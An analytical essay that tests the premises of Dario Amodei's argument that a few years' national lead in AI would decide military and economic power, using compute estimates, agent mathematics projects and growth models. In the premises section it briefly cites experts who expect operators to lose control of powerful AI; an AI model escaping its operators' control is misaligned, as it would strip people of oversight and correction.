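# Would a national lead in AI decide military and economic power? The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" argument

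## The claim that a few years' lead in AI would decide national power

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for a very capable AI system running in millions of copies under one owner. He introduced it in 2024, in an essay mostly about medicine, science and poverty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that if AI will soon be such a country, or "anything remotely close to it", it will probably be the main source of military and economic power for any nation, and a rival only a few years behind may be unable to respond.

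Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses whose owner assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence gathering and analysis, and general science, among other tasks. In his view, a nation with this kind of AI facing one without it, or one three years behind, could resemble an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons and thought it might matter even more.

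Amodei therefore argues that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries, and that the United States should widen and tighten its export controls on China. The technology site The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei has a stake in the answer because his company, Anthropic, sells frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026, and it campaigns for chip controls that also hold back its Chinese competitors. Investors like to hear that nobody can catch the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic pitch deck as saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026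 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. This stake is a reason to check the premises one at a time, but it doesn't make the claim false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the core of the argument by 2014, years before Anthropic existed.

### Four essays, from medicine to military superiority

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" began as shorthand for Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which lists six properties. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to programming. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory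 equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei was less optimistic in that essay about international conflict than about disease, because he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. Under his proposed "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use the lead to achieve "robust military superiority" and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that side with it. If all went well, the superiority would become a "durable advantage".

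Amodei gave a mechanism for that last step in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to the American frontier at lower cost. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, and he described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027, depending on whether China gets them. If China does, both powers would have their country of geniuses, and China might well pull ahead because it could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China does not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. Amodei hedged this heavily and said it was unclear whether the one-sided world would last.

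A year later, Amodei took a more urgent tone in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asked readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world. They can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thought a competent adviser's report would call this the most serious national security threat in a century, possibly ever. If one country's military had such a workforce and other countries had nothing equivalent, he wrote, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice. The 50 million is a hypothetical figure in the essay, but the headline of Fortune's report, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), turned it into a prediction about every AI cluster. The 100 million figure from June also looks hypothetical.

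In the June 2026 version of the claim, a country would lose even if its AI were only three years out of date, whereas in the January version the losing side had no comparable AI.

### The premises, and the evidence that bears on each

Amodei has not set the argument out step by step. It seems to need six premises.

1. Powerful AI arrives soon. The evidence is the trend in what models can do. Amodei relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power, and on a jump within four years from models that could barely write a coherent line of code to models that write most of the code at major AI companies. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In June 2026 he expected it after another year or two, if the scaling laws hold.

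2. It runs in millions of copies. This is mostly arithmetic about compute, the stock of advanced chips available to train and run AI. Numbers can also make up for some lack of quality. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes the point that when attempts are cheap, an AI system is worth setting to work even if each try has a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. Strategic advantage may then depend less on scarce experts and more on chips and energy.

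3. The owner can assign the copies to any task. An AI that writes excellent code may or may not be good at planning a campaign or judging an agent's report. Tests of AI on real work bear on this, and so does the record of what armies and intelligence services already get out of it.

4. The copies' work becomes weapons and output. Economic models address how far thinking can stand in for factories, energy and time. Past battles between unequally equipped armies show what better weapons were worth once somebody had built them.

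5. The follower cannot copy the leader's AI in time. Here the evidence is the measured gap between American and Chinese AI today, and the speed at which rivals took up earlier technologies, nuclear weapons included.

6. The state commands the AI workforce. Private companies build the leading American models, so this is partly a question of law and politics. It is also a technical question. Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others, and they note that its proponents assume the operators can keep such AI under control. Another camp of experts agrees about the power and expects the operators to lose control of it.

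If the six premises were independent, someone who gave each an 80% chance should put the conclusion at about 26%. The figure should be somewhat higher, because several of the premises tend to be true or false together. For example, AI good enough to do most research would speed up weapons design and also leave a follower less time to catch up.

Amodei himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt that intelligence quickly produces hardware. Intelligence is not "magic fairy dust", he wrote in 2024. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help much once the planes run out. He listed other limits, including the speed of experiments and machinery, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and physics. He expected these limits to be strict at first and intelligence to find ways around many of them later. Ten million geniuses working on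 drone manufacture still need factories, motors and explosives. In January 2026, Amodei responded to the related worry that AI has no body by writing that it could take over existing robots and speed up the development of new ones. That may be right, but it takes time. A country three years ahead has to design better weapons, build them in quantity and train forces to use them before the three years run out, unless the lead renews itself along the way.

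### Behind in what, and by how much

A lead is the time the follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Amodei wrote of a nation "behind in AI by 3 years" without saying what it was behind in, which could be at least three things.

A lead in models is the time the follower needs to match the leader's current best model. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. A lead in compute concerns chips, and Amodei put China several years behind the United States in its ability to produce frontier chips in quantity. A lead in adoption is the time until the follower's army and firms use AI as much as the leader's do. Amodei thought China might have an advantage in military adoption if the models were equal.

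So on his own estimates, the American lead was under a year in models, several years in chip production, and possibly negative in military use. A three-year lead best matches the chip gap. But chips mainly determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast it can train the next one, and a shortage does not make existing copies worse. A follower with equally good models and a tenth of the chips would have 10 million geniuses against 100 million of equal ability, so the comparison between Marines and swordsmen would not apply.

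An American lead in chips also depends on other governments continuing to cooperate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby called complete national independence in AI "kind of a crazy objective", because even the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and on chip factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. He preferred to ask who holds the choke points in the supply chain. This reliance on other countries supports Amodei's preference for a coalition.

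In the extreme case, a lead in AI would confer what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Marines who rout swordsmen have shown a smaller advantage than this. A country that is behind in AI but has nuclear weapons might lose every conventional battle and still deter an invasion. Amodei doubts that the deterrent would hold, because powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, though he allows that none of this may be feasible.

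In Bostrom's account, the length of a lead matters less than how much progress happens during it. Grace reports that leading technological projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A lead of that length is decisive only if an extraordinary amount of progress happens in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every year. A follower eight months behind then always has about 63% of the leader's capability. If capability instead doubles every month, a follower eight months behind has about 0.4%.

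Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this kind of reasoning two years before Amodei's June essay. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he judged that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence, AI far beyond the smartest humans, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge in the Gulf War. He put that edge at 20 to 30 years of military technology, and he expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the same 20 to 30 years of progress.

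That is close to Amodei's number. But Aschenbrenner added that "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. For a six-month lead to match the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than normal, which is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to build anything. Aschenbrenner instead suggested that the leader might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman AI in a few months, and that the first superhuman systems might disable a rival's forces, for example by hacking, before anyone had deployed such systems widely.

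There are therefore two separate claims, and Amodei makes both. The first is that a large gap decides the contest by itself, as in the Marines comparison. The second is that a small gap grows until it is large. In January 2026 he warned of a "runaway advantage" as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Evidence against one claim is not necessarily evidence against the other. If the follower is only eight months behind, the Marines comparison does not apply, but the gap could still grow. The second claim fails if AI speeds up AI research only a little, but a country that was three years behind would still be in trouble.

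### The case that leads fade

The main rival view is that AI will spread to other countries and through economies and armies, much as earlier technologies did, a process called diffusion. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a technological advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that it usually sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption in American policy that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position, which it calls the "durable lead assumption". It gives rapid gains in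 computational efficiency as the most important reason why AI spreads. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that companies with present levels of cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing their models, and that a nation afraid of falling behind may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. It also argues that very advanced AI could give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI but none over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind.

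Christiano's 10,000-fold figure is too high for a contest between countries, because a state that already produces a large share of the world's output needs a far smaller multiple to pull away from one rival. The point about efficiency is stronger, and Amodei's own estimate supports part of it. In January 2025 he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate the cost falls 64-fold in three years, so a follower could reproduce the leader's three-year-old model for less than 2% of its original cost.

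Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same trend. Leading companies spend the savings on smarter models, so falling costs let a follower match what the leader had earlier, but not what it has now. That is good enough for the follower if some fixed level of AI can secure its software and defend its borders, because falling costs will bring it to that level after a delay. Amodei thinks no fixed level is enough, because drones and cyberdefences will hold only against an attacker whose AI is no better than the defender's. Even if he is right, a follower eight or nine months behind, which is about where he placed DeepSeek, will be decisively outmatched only if AI speeds up AI research enough to make the gap much larger before the follower can copy or steal the leader's work.

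## Counting the AI workforce and dividing it among tasks

Amodei did not explain how he arrived at 100 million geniuses, but it is easy to check the figure roughly by dividing the compute an owner can devote to running AI by the compute one AI worker uses. An AI worker is one running copy of a system, counted as if it were one employee. The compute per worker is the harder number to estimate, because it depends on how much computing equals a day of human work.

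### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, OpenAI could produce each day in autumn 2025. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute). At realistic rates of use, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's model, probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggested about 20 trillion, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model. Epoch AI used a median of 19 trillion.

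The next step, converting tokens into workers, is much rougher. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI had 80 million AI workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used tests by METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks and then tries AI on them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A full day's work then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods produced a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

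The METR method is probably the best of these because it compares amounts of finished work, but it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 could do at all. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million workers in 2025, and no number of GPT-5 copies would have matched a genius in a field where GPT-5 was mediocre.

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed made a simpler estimate from prices and running costs that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, again only on tasks that models can already do. Each chip therefore does two hours of work per hour, which is fairly close to the figure of about five implied by Epoch AI's median.

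At Epoch AI's rate, 100 million AI workers need about 7 million H100-equivalents, and at Milkweed's rate they need about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holding at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total of about 20 million. Amodei's workforce would therefore have occupied between a third and five-sixths of the world's AI chips in early 2026. Global capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a year later the same workforce would need between a tenth and a quarter of the chips.

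No AI developer had that much to itself. Based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five leading American developers together used about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI chips do other work. Likely uses include image generation, recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. But OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate and used half its chips to run models, as it did in 2025, it could run 100 million workers by about the middle of 2027. Amodei's figure is therefore about right for one leading company in 2027, provided that running a genius takes no more compute than running GPT-5 did.

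That condition could fail in either direction. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls quickly, so a given set of chips might run more workers. But AI often first reaches a new level of ability by reasoning at great length, which uses many tokens, so the first geniuses might be few and expensive. If each needed ten times as much computing as a GPT-5 worker, the same chips would run only 10 million, and Amodei's teams of 10 million would shrink to 1 million.

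### Copies, speed and working hours

Earlier writers reached numbers as large as Amodei's in other ways. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, did so in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He compared the computing needed to train an AI system with the computing needed to run it. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive in about 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used to train it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. Karnofsky's exact figures matter less than the ratio between them. If training takes vastly more computing than running, anyone who can build such a system can also run a very large number of copies.

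In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the chips of 2027 to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute is about 500 tokens, which would reduce his estimate to 20 million.

AI 2027, an influential forecast of very fast AI progress, has a much smaller workforce when measured by the number of copies. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to it, Dean (2025) projected that the leading company would run about 300,000 copies in early 2027, using only 6% of its compute. He expected the copies to think about 20 times as fast as people and work around the clock, so each would do as much as 60 people working eight-hour days. Together they would do the work of 18 million people.

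Amodei's definition of powerful AI is ambiguous in the same way, because he expects millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies working day and night at ten times human speed do the work of 30 million people. His 100 million geniuses could therefore be little more than 3 million copies. If he meant 100 million copies at that speed, they would do the work of 3 billion people, and OpenAI would not have enough chips until about 2029, even at its recent rate of growth.

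An owner can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In one of Dean's examples, a set of 1,000 specialised chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times faster cuts total output by more than 90%. That may be worthwhile when each step of a project depends on the one before, because extra workers don't help in that case.

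### What ten times as many workers are worth

Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as many discoveries, because they have the same ideas, wait for each other's results and queue for the same equipment. If, for illustration, the pace of research grew with the square root of headcount, ten times as many researchers would give about 3.2 times the pace, and a hundred times as many would give ten times the pace.

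A country with fewer chips can therefore match the leader in one field if it neglects the others. Suppose the leader has 100 million geniuses and assigns 10 million to each of ten fields, while the follower has equally good AI but a tenth of the chips. If the follower puts all 10 million of its geniuses on weapons research, it matches the leader there but does nothing else. If it divides them as the leader does, it has 1 million in each field and works at about a third of the leader's pace.

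Returns diminish much faster than this under Aschenbrenner's estimate. He thought a million times more effort in AI research would speed up progress about tenfold, which he called a conservative guess. If that relation held at every scale, ten times the workers would raise the pace by only about 47%. His main reason for expecting such a small speedup was that AI researchers need chips for experiments, and the supply of chips would not grow with the number of researchers. He did expect them to use the chips better. People at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

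He also said that perhaps the most compelling objection he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. If extra research effort speeds up progress so much, why don't the tens of thousands of machine learning academics contribute more to what the frontier companies achieve? One plausible answer is that academics have plenty of ideas but few chips, which would make chips a tighter limit on progress than ideas.

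Dean built this limit into his forecast. By late 2027 his leading company spends 35% of its compute on experiments and 6% on running AI researchers, because any more researchers would have too few experiments to run. The number of copies only doubles during 2027, from 300,000 to 600,000, while the multiplier on the speed of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000. Even in this forecast, which is among the most aggressive, nearly all of the increase has to come from better workers rather than more of them. A country with many more chips would therefore benefit mainly through the experiments it could run and the better models those experiments produced.

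Relatively few workers could make a difference to AI research, though. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier companies at around 10,000. Seven million AI workers would be about 700 times that number, while adding little to the world's workforce. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same comparison and predicts that even thousands of human-level AI researchers would speed up progress substantially. It also lists reasons why runaway improvement might not follow, the first being that AI could stop improving for a while at around human level.

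Few measured values exist. The investor Tunguz, writing about OpenAI's internal use of agents, compared a 40-fold rise in compute spending with a threefold rise in work-hours. At that rate, work-hours roughly double for each tenfold increase in spending, which falls between the square-root illustration and Aschenbrenner's guess. This is weak evidence because it measures work-hours rather than discoveries. Humans also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

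### Teams of agents in mathematics

The best evidence on what teams of AI agents can do comes from mathematics. In 2026 dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. The agents rewrote a known proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

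The agents produced about 6 billion tokens. By Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per day of human thought, that is 25,000 working days, or about a century of work for one person. If there were 50 agents, each produced tokens at about 15 times the rate of human thought. So on this task, a small group of agents already had the speed and much of the independence that Amodei attributes to powerful AI.

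Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can find something useful to prove next. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, also occasionally told them what to do first. If a few dozen agents need this much organisation for a task with a published solution, 10 million agents working on military strategy will need much more.

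The company Axiom went on to a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians wrote in roughly 15,000 pages over several decades. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work went beyond translation in at least one place, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding a problem in a published argument and using a different route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

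A team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured a 4.2-fold speedup from running tasks in parallel on the same classification, Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026) reported in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. The part finished by August 2026 contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain in which each depended on the one before had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could finish at most 66 times as fast as a single agent, because they would have to complete those 458 levels in order.

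The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the Anthropic result. The theorem was already known to be true, and the change is that checking is faster. AI also produces new mathematics in addition to translating existing work, and Anthropic gives recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

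The better reason for caution is that mathematics suits AI teams unusually well. An agent using Lean can check almost at once whether a step is correct, and a failed attempt uses up only tokens. When a rocket motor fails, the motor is lost and the engineers may need weeks to find out why. Two agents can also prove two theorems separately in Lean and be certain that the results fit together, whereas the parts of a missile affect each other through heat and vibration in ways that no specification fully captures. And a finished drone design, unlike a finished proof, is worth little until a factory has built it thousands of times.

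Some military work, like mathematics, can be checked quickly. Software either runs or crashes, and an attempt to break into a copy of an enemy's network gives feedback within seconds. An AI workforce should therefore help first and most with cyber operations and weapons software, and later with weapon engines and explosives.

### When thinking is not the slow part

As another illustration, suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, 60% of it spent on building and testing. Even if AI does all the thinking instantly, the programme still takes six years. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, it takes 6.4 years. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the first tenfold speed-up, and the remaining millions of geniuses save only about five months more. Even with instant thinking, the leader would have to halve the time spent on building and testing to finish within a three-year lead.

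Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He expected AI to produce many more candidates, which he thought would overload regulators unless the process was reformed. He also listed ways to shorten the process, such as simulating toxicity instead of testing on several animal species, and choosing doses more accurately so that trials can be smaller.

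The same applies to weapons, up to a point. Simulation can replace some test flights, better designs need fewer rounds of correction, and a government at war can drop peacetime rules, so the 60% is not fixed. But simulations shouldn't be trusted without data from real tests, especially for a new kind of weapon, and an army that skips tests may discover the weapon's faults in combat.

### Amodei's five tasks

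Amodei's five teams of 10 million geniuses would run into very different limits.

Military strategy probably benefits least from adding more AI workers. A country can carry out only one plan at a time, and the ten-millionth strategist is unlikely to improve it much. Good planning depends on knowing what the enemy has and intends, and more thought about the same poor information soon stops helping. Amodei similarly argued in 2024 that even very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can today. Wars are also rare, so planners get little feedback on whether their methods work. The strategists would be more useful checking plans for mistakes and working on logistics, where they could improve thousands of small decisions about fuel, spare parts and transport.

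Drone manufacture is nearly the opposite, since ideas are plentiful and the output is physical. A drone needs motors, batteries, magnets, chips and often explosives, and a factory needs machine tools and people or robots to run them. AI can design a cheaper drone, write its software and rearrange a production line. If this doubled the output of every American plant, a rival with four times as many plants would still make twice as many drones, though perhaps worse ones.

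That is a realistic worry for the United States, because Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of their parts. The country that leads in AI may trail in drone manufacturing, which is what AI needs most for this task. Amodei seems to accept some of this, since he wants his democratic coalition to make sure it collectively produces enough AI-powered drones, and he names AI-driven manufacturing as a separate goal.

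Weapons research needs prototypes, materials and test ranges. A range can host only so many tests a week, and a team of 10 million geniuses would produce far more designs than it could test. The team's most valuable skill would be choosing which few to build. If the geniuses were much better at that than human engineers, they would learn more from each test, much as Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers to get more from each experiment. This gain would come from the quality of their judgment, so a few thousand of them might deliver most of it.

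A large AI workforce would help intelligence agencies more with analysis than with most kinds of collection. Agencies gather more recordings, images and messages than their staff can go through, and an AI workforce could go through all of them. Amodei warned that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information, and the same methods would work on foreign soldiers and officials. But someone first has to obtain the secret material, through a human source, a satellite in the right place, a tapped cable or a hacked computer network. Only hacking needs little besides thought and a connection, so it is the method an AI workforce could most directly use to obtain material itself.

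Amodei has argued in detail that returns to intelligence are high in general science. He argued that a large part of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that many more talented researchers could increase the rate tenfold or more. He noted that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of the bacterial system CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries also do not depend on each other, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

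This is a good argument for biology, where better ideas were apparently available for decades before anyone had them. Amodei did not extend it to every science. He thought particle physicists, for example, already have many clever theories but lack the data to choose between them, so greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. It is unclear whether weapons research is more like biology or particle physics. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison also assumes a tenfold pace, but the resulting designs would exist only on paper until someone built them.

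### If AI also runs the factories

Amodei frames this in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field, and he proposed asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. It may help very little where something else is in short supply. In a footnote, he applied this to AI that builds better AI, which he thought would probably happen but would matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit the effect.

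That is in tension with Amodei's June 2026 essay, in which a three-year gap in AI alone could put one side as far ahead as Marines are of swordsmen. The two views are compatible if intelligence gets around the physical limits within those three years. In 2024 Amodei expected intelligence to get around them gradually, by inventing faster experiments or building the tools to collect missing data, but he did not say how long this would take for industry.

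Others expect it to happen faster. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader replied that, for most of the bottlenecks, he did not see how anyone could be confident that they couldn't be sped up or avoided. He also thought Amodei had neglected the possibility of AI far more capable than the best human researchers. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would soon solve robotics and that an "industrial explosion" would follow, an idea the research organisation Forethought has also worked on.

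The process could start without robots. An AI that can see through a phone or headset can tell untrained people which part to fit and which screw to turn, making many of them competent factory workers within days. A country could then staff new plants much faster than it can train technicians. This gain is large but limited by the number of workers in the country and how much each can do by hand. China has more factory workers than the United States, so the same technique would help it more.

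Robots could remove that limit, because factories can make robots and robots can build and staff factories. The effect of a lead would then depend on how long this industry takes to double in size. If it doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during a three-year lead. A country that began with a quarter of its rival's capacity would, if the rival stood still, draw level after two years and have twice as much after three. If the industry doubled every three months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in three years, and the starting position would hardly matter. If it doubled every three years, the leader would have only twice its original capacity when the follower's AI caught up.

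The doubling time depends on machinery, mines, power stations and transport, since a robot factory needs all of these to copy itself. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research would probably have advanced proportionally less than anything digital, and that this would give people strong reasons and more money to work on the physical bottlenecks.

The follower's industry might also grow. Directing a worker through a headset, or a robot on an assembly line, may require AI far less capable than the world's best. If three-year-old AI is good enough for this work, both countries' industries could start to grow within three years of each other, and the follower might begin from the larger base. The leader would then need its industry to double quickly, or a way to use its early robots to stop the follower from building its own.

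## Economic models of a lead that grows or fades

Two papers model whether a country that is ahead in AI would keep pulling away from its rivals. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) compares the growth of whole economies. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, follows the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between two blocs. Both find that a lead could grow until the follower hardly mattered, though most economists expect nothing like this. Both results depend on AI replacing nearly all human labour, and they weaken quickly if the follower can copy what the leader has.

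### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asked whether the leading country could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies have doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history, and two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. He expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do all cognitive and physical work. Today a country can reinvest its output in machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could also reinvest output in more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

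He illustrated this with a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy on this curve grows at the rate kY, where Y is its current size, so its growth rate doubles when its size doubles. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. The larger grows at 2% a year at first and the smaller at 1%. After 40 years the larger has reached 10 and the smaller about 1.67, a ratio of 6 to 1. After 49 years the ratio is 51 to 1, and at 50 years the formula makes the larger economy infinite. Real growth would hit physical limits before then.

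The smaller economy in this example reaches size 2, where the larger one began, after 50 years, and it remains exactly 50 years behind. A lead measured in years, as Amodei measured it, therefore never changes on this curve, but it produces a larger gap in size as growth speeds up. A follower three years behind would face a leader 2.5 times its size when the leader's economy takes a year to double. The leader would have 90% of their combined output only when its economy was doubling in about ten weeks. Davidson thinks that output could eventually double in weeks, but he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI.

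The equation leaves out trade, and Davidson corrected for that first. Countries that trade heavily grow more like one economy, so the size of the trading bloc is what counts. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might get there through AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be 73%.) The comparison assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish. Alliances are a better route, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of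 world output.

But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposed that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. If the United States produced more than half of world output before the break, it would still do so afterwards. He thought it could use that strong position to negotiate a trade deal that avoided the loss, or could withdraw from trade gradually.

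This works only if both sides lose about equally. If an American bloc with 55% of world output shrank to a third of its size while the rest of the world shrank only to half, the bloc's share would drop to 45%, and the rest of the world would pull away instead. An economy that doubles every year would also need about 19 months to recover from a threefold loss, which is more than half of a three-year lead.

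Davidson found the third objection, diffusion, much harder to answer. A leader has to discover new technologies, but a follower can buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's (distillation). He thought that even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. Workers in a German factory might follow instructions from American AI to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer.

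People may also refuse to join a bloc if they foresee being left out of a smaller one later. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thought this might not stop a bloc from forming, since a shared ideology might hold it together and a national government can prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson tentatively concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thought this would most likely happen through a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend the existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Amodei proposes something similar. But chip controls alone would fall far short of what Davidson describes, because the coalition would also have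 to restrict access to its AI and to the products its AI designs.

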